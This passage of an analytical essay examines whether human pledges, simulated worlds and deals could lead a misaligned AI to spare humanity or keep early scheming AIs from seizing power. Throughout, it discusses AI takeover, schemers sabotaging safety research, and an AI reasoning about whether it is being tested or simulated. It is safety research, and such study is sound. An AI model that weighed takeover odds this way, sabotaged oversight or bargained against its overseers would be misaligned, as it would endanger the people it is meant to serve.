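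This is less clear for an AI that wants only to survive. Matolcsi allows such an AI some chance of survival even if it harms people, partly so that the arrangement doesn't count as a threat. But an AI that could expect the survivors to switch it off three times out of four might still see the arrangement as a threat.

A commenter objected to deceiving young AIs at all, and expected that fully grown superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who did. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to fool them, since the deals he offered were good by their own standards. He had used "bamboozle" in his title because Soares had. His reply is a reasonable defense of the basic offer, but not of interfering with an AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances. Matolcsi himself felt conflicted about that suggestion and thought the proposal could work without it.

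### Whether the simulations would be wrong

The survivors would create simulated worlds in which an AI takes over and may kill many people. If survivors had a measure of one in a million and offered ten planets in each simulation, they would need about 100,000 simulations in each surviving branch to compensate victors for the loss of the Earth alone. With eight billion people in each simulation, 800 trillion simulated people would experience a takeover, about one for every ten people the scheme could save. The survivors could run fewer simulations and offer more planets in each, but an AI that ignores unlikely possibilities might then ignore the chance that it is in a simulation.

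Matolcsi thinks everyone the survivors create should eventually be happy to have existed. He would prefer to fill the simulations with humans and animals that have no experiences, or with willing actors from outside. If the AI could detect this, the survivors would have to create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering. He acknowledges that not everyone believes every harm can be made up for.

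The AI itself can't be an actor, and it may be conscious. The survivors couldn't avoid this problem by simulating only AIs that aren't conscious, because a conscious AI in base reality would then know it wasn't in a simulation.

Other moral limits would give the same kind of clue. An AI that was constantly miserable and would never be glad to exist could conclude that decent humans would not have created it in a simulation. It could then kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. Matolcsi considers such an AI unlikely and would accept the risk rather than create one deliberately. He also says a simulated AI might create a miserable being to test whether anyone would step in. The survivors would treat this as a forbidden test and stop it.

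### How much the survivors could buy

If an AI has linear values, the survivors can't get more from it by using simulations than by trading between branches. Soares argued that humans couldn't get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half. He also argued that they couldn't supply the resources for the simulations from whatever the AI gave them, because they would never have more to offer than it had given up. Matolcsi accepted both points, so he asks for one planet and expects the AI's compensation to come from worlds where humans won.

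An Earth share is therefore a realistic aim if survivors are common enough, and a survival share is easier still, but a cosmic share is unrealistic. An AI that thought it had a one in eleven chance of being in a simulation would give up 10% of its resources only for a reward worth ten times as much. That reward is everything in reach, and the survivors would owe it for a single simulation. Only an AI with limited goals might give humans more, and it would also be open to offers from others.

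The behavior Matolcsi wants to reward doesn't include keeping human agreements. As with trade between branches, the possibility of being in a simulation would give the AI a reason to honor a sharing pledge only if it expected the survivors to make doing so a condition of the reward.

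## What a signed human pledge could change

Suppose the leading AI developers and their governments sign a pledge that whoever wins will share 10% of everything, and a misaligned AI then takes over. We can apply the test from the beginning to the pledge itself by asking what the AI would do differently because people had signed it.

### The case that it carries no weight

The simplest answer is that the pledge would not change what the AI does. The AI isn't a party to it, gained nothing when the humans signed, and can't be forced to honor it.

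The misaligned AI also lacks the reason to pay that Parfit's hitchhiker has, because the humans would have signed the same pledge and built the same AI whatever it later did. Logical decision theory therefore gives it no more reason to honor the pledge than causal decision theory does.

International law treats outsiders to an agreement similarly. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. If two countries agree that everyone should catch a tenth less fish, the treaty doesn't oblige a third country to catch less.

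The Convention makes it harder to impose duties on an outsider than to give it benefits. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 presumes that a third state agrees to a right unless there is a sign that it doesn't. An AI isn't a state, so these rules are only an analogy, but they suggest that humans could more easily use a pledge to give an AI benefits than to impose duties on it.

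An AI that had seized a signatory's government might count as that government's successor, but revolutionary governments don't always honor their predecessors' commitments. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's debts in 1918 even though their foreign creditors were powerful countries, and an AI that had taken over would have no such creditors to worry about.

Developers could instead ask the AI to sign the pledge. The AI would then have made its own promise, but developers would face the problem of legibility, since they couldn't tell whether it meant to keep its word.

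All this seems right for an AI that doesn't care what humans want or what they would have done if they had won. A signed pledge might still influence an AI that cares about either.

### Telling the AI what people would accept

An AI that already wants to leave humans something could misjudge what they want, and a pledge could help it avoid such mistakes. Matolcsi included some guidance of this kind alongside the terms of his offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He says he doesn't need the AI to work out the best possible future, but if it wants to improve the Earth, he would like it to defer largely to what people in 2024 would have approved of.

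A pledge that states people's preferences could matter a lot when the AI would give up only slightly more by choosing what they prefer. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could probably keep people alive either as uploads or in their bodies. If it chose uploading because that was tidier, it would kill everyone who regards uploading as death. A sentence in the pledge about uploading might prevent this.

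However, an AI clever enough to take over could probably use everything else people have written to predict what they would accept, or it could ask them. Existing proposals also contain little information about those preferences. The Windfall Clause has a detailed schedule of payments, but an AI couldn't learn from it whether people would rather live on a protected Earth or in a simulation.

Knowing what people want also doesn't make the AI willing to give up more, and it could even lead the AI to give up less. If the AI that would have left humans about 20,000 galaxies read that they would be content with the Earth, it might leave them only the Earth.

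### The pledge as training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which for future models would include a famous pledge. The hope is that reading so much about human agreements would lead an AI to value keeping them.

But an AI can learn that an agreement exists without wanting to keep it. *Being honest with AIs*, a 2025 Redwood Research proposal by Lukas Finnveden, mentions work at Anthropic on changing models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents. Changing what an AI ultimately wants could be much harder. In the web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI on a special dataset about keeping deals would help.

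A pledge would influence the AI less than a dataset made for the purpose. The AI would also read accounts of broken treaties and many predictions that AIs will ignore agreements with humans, and it might learn from those instead.

Even a very faint preference could be enough for the AI to leave Earth to humans. Honoring a 10% pledge would require a much stronger preference, which seems far too much to expect from a few documents among trillions of words of training data.

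If the text did change the AI's values, the pledge would pass the test, because the AI would have acted differently without it. But the signatures might have contributed little, since a popular novel about an AI that honors a human treaty could have the same effect on training. The main advantage of a signed treaty is that people would probably write much more about it than about an unsigned draft.

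### Evidence about human winners

Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give AIs evidence. He hoped that an AI that took over would find it and see that some humans really meant to reward AIs that spared people. The AI could then infer that people in similar but luckier civilizations had made the same plans, since they too would have been unsure beforehand whether they would succeed.

A pledge signed by many governments could be stronger evidence than one person's post. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that human survivors would pay for its good behavior. It also thinks that 60% of civilizations that would pay sign a public pledge to do so first, compared with 30% of those that wouldn't. When it finds such a pledge, its estimate should rise to

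(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3

If the AI's only doubt is whether survivors will honor the agreement, a signed pledge lowers what they must offer from just over five times what the AI would lose by sparing people to just over three times. But if civilizations that won't honor the agreement sign just as often as those that will, the AI learns nothing from the pledge.

Commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* dispute whether such a promise means anything. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised people to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme after superintelligence arrives, because acausal trade could be dangerous. Wei Dai didn't see how anyone could bind their future self today, so he thought an AI couldn't know whether the survivors would keep the promise.

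Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he might later change his mind. He was afraid that an AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent this seemed obviously worthwhile. A million years after a happy outcome, he and his friends would be safe, and he might no longer want to give up ten planets for one. He worried that if he promised only to think about it, his future self would decide that only the total amount of good mattered and keep the planets. He therefore proposed to go through with the scheme as long as it had no serious new problems and its downsides and benefits still looked roughly as they did in 2024.

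Dai thought such a pledge was just one agent yelling at another to do something it didn't want to do. Like the child's vow to buy comic books, it would have no moral or practical force for a future self who disagreed. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known some adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who promised to follow through.

Matolcsi accepted that he couldn't make a truly binding commitment, but he was asking for only a hundred-millionth of the future. Dai suggested that we might keep such a small vow because we are unsure whether we owe something to our former selves, and people in the future probably won't have that doubt. Future utilitarians would also mind the loss more than we do, because they wouldn't run out of good ways to use resources.

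A hundred-millionth of everything in reach is about 200 galaxies, and a person with linear values wouldn't give that up without a reason. But to do so, they would only need to give honoring past promises a weight of about a hundred-millionth. Dai's objection succeeds if nearly everyone eventually gives it no weight, while Matolcsi needs only a small minority who give it some weight and have enough resources. I don't think either has shown which is more likely.

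Institutions are better placed than individuals to keep old promises, because each party to a treaty can demand that the others keep it. But each party to a sharing pledge would demand its own share. None of them would gain by making the winner share with an AI in another branch or in a simulation, and an ordinary sharing pledge doesn't mention sharing with such AIs. Matolcsi also thinks his proposal is natural enough that many people would come up with it. If so, a clever AI would expect some survivors to have thought of it, whether or not it found a pledge.

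### A share for AIs if humans win

A pledge could also promise AIs a share if humans keep control. This would give misaligned AIs some insurance against losing, which an agreement made only among humans doesn't give them.

Suppose an AI has a probability x of seizing everything if it tries, and gets nothing if it fails. Humans promise it a fraction s of everything if it doesn't try. Let q be the chance that it actually gets paid, which depends both on whether humans keep their word and on whether they stay in control long enough to do so. An AI with linear values should accept if

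qs > x

With the square-root values from the earlier examples, it should accept if q√s > x, or equivalently if s > (x/q)². The table shows the share that humans would have to exceed.

| AI's chance of taking over | Linear values, certain of payment | Square-root values, certain of payment | Linear values, 50% chance of payment | Square-root values, 50% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.04% |
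| 10% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | impossible | impossible |

An AI whose satisfaction levels off faster as it gains resources would accept much less. If one galaxy gave it 95% of the satisfaction it could ever have, it should prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 90% chance of the universe. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought the case for offering deals to such AIs was extremely strong, because they would want so little of what humans could one day have.

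The pledge works only if it depends on the AI's behavior. Take an AI with linear values and a 10% chance of seizing all 100 units of a resource. Without a pledge, it gains 10 units on average by trying. If humans promise it 20 units only if it doesn't try, trying leaves it 10 units worse off on average than holding back. But if they promise it 20 units whenever they win, even after a failed attempt, it can expect 28 units by trying and 20 by holding back. The unconditional pledge reduces the gain from trying from 10 units to 8, which would stop the AI only if trying had some other downside. With square-root values, the same pledge reduces the gain by about 45%, but the AI still does better by trying.

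*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* raises a moral difficulty with making rewards conditional. If an AI wants something that takes almost no resources, its developers may be wrong to withhold it. But if they provide it unconditionally, they can't also use it as an incentive.

Humans also need a reason to offer the share. If both they and the AI have linear values, humans would give up at most a share x to remove a probability x of losing everything, and the AI would demand at least x. Neither side could gain from the deal, just as the two rivals with linear values gained nothing by insuring each other.

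The central idea of Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is that there is more to gain if a weak AI can help humans against a stronger one. A schemer is an AI that secretly works toward goals its developers didn't intend, and an early one has little chance of taking over by itself. It might sabotage safety research in the hope that some later AI will take over and share its goals. But the later AI may want something different, and the two can't agree on terms because the later one doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make the early AI an offer now.

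Suppose the early AI has a 1% chance of taking over, a later AI has a 50% chance, and humans have a 49% chance of keeping control. With the early AI's help, humans could raise their chance to 80% and reduce the later AI's to 20%. If humans promise the early AI 2% of everything in return, it can expect 1.6% instead of 1%, and humans can expect 78.4% instead of 49%, so both gain even if both value resources linearly.

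The opportunity to make a deal may not last. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes how a rapid jump in ability could turn an AI that developers can fully control into one that even $100 billion wouldn't satisfy. Humans might also refuse to pay an AI that would use its share for something horrific.

### Whether an AI could believe the promise

Humans control most of what an AI sees and remembers, and they regularly test it in invented situations, so an AI that receives an offer could reasonably suspect another test. Even if the offer is genuine, the people making it may not have the authority to do so. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people alive today can't commit the resources of the far future, and a single company can commit even less. A pledge signed by many governments would reduce this problem but not remove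 it.

Finnveden makes three proposals to help AIs trust what developers tell them:

- Developers should not deceive AIs about deals, or run experiments that closely resemble real offers without following through.
- They should choose a special string of text and never lie to an AI when it is present, except in the text used for the first stage of training.
- They should compensate AIs that suffer because they helped humans, especially if the humans had misled them.

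Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a sample policy for a company. A pair of tags would mark statements the AI could trust. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, log every authorized use, and have a compliance officer review the log every quarter. It would reserve the right to test some models with false statements between the tags, but would first train those models to expect this. It would also save the weights (the numbers set by training) of every model it deployed, so it could compensate the model later.

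An AI might also recognize years of online argument about a public promise as genuine, because a company would struggle to fake that much discussion. Using training data to provide this evidence seems better than hoping the AI will absorb a wish to honor the pledge, since the AI only has to believe something true. But the more developers train models on invented documents, the less an AI can trust what it remembers reading.

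An AI can't sue anyone who cheats it, so *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent misaligned AIs. Developers would donate money for a particular AI, and the trustees would invest most of it until the world was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees, though the trustees would still need enough power to collect what humans owed it.

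Developers have only a short record of keeping promises to AIs. Anthropic has committed to storing its models' weights, which would make it possible to pay the models later but doesn't entitle them to a share of anything. Greenblatt offered a version of Anthropic's model Claude a deal in exchange for revealing whether it objected to its training, and Finnveden praises the experiment because the researchers kept their main commitments. Claude had still received false information about its situation, though the person responsible for model welfare told it the truth when it asked to talk. Finnveden also found that one experiment in the earlier "sleeper agents" research was much like a real offer, but the researchers didn't follow through even when the model confessed.

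These are small promises, and the people who made them still needed the models' cooperation. If humans won and became secure, they would need nothing more from an early AI. Like Hume's weak creatures, it would then depend on human honor for its share. Dai's doubts about future people apply here too. But humans can at least leave evidence for their successors through laws, trustees and public records. Successors who cared about their reputation or the AI's welfare might act on it.

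It is also unclear whether present AIs want anything in the sense a bargain requires, a question Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* discusses. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sets a lower standard, under which some kind of deal is worth making with an AI if it behaves better when offered one and responds to whether people keep their word, even if its goals aren't very consistent.

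### Why the promise stops working after a takeover

All of this affects an AI while it is deciding whether to seize power. Finnveden isn't optimistic about deals with an AI that has a very good chance of winning. No company could give it 80% of all future resources in return for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. Once it has won, humans have nothing left to offer it, and it already has far more than they promised.

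A pledge to AIs could therefore prevent a takeover without giving a victor any reason to share.

An AI that took over might feel some obligation to people who had offered it a fair deal. Finnveden suggests that an AI may be less inclined to disempower humanity if humanity has treated it cooperatively. But an AI that felt a strong obligation would probably have accepted the deal. For an AI that took over anyway to honor the deal out of fairness, its sense of fairness would have to grow stronger once it no longer needed anything from us.

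Humans could also promise to pay only those AIs that would have shared if they had won. Developers wouldn't need to know in advance what an AI would do, because if humans kept control, they could later run its saved weights in realistic simulations of a takeover, with much better tools, and see whether it shared. An AI that followed logical decision theory might then honor the bargain even in a branch where it had won, so that it would be paid in branches where humans had won. This is the same trade as the one with survivors, with the same limits on how much they could give. The pledge would matter only as evidence that humans meant to pay.

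A successful offer would also change which AIs still took over. AIs with diminishing returns on resources and some trust in humans would be the most likely to accept it. The AIs that took over anyway would more often be ones that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, or that never believed humans would keep their pledge.
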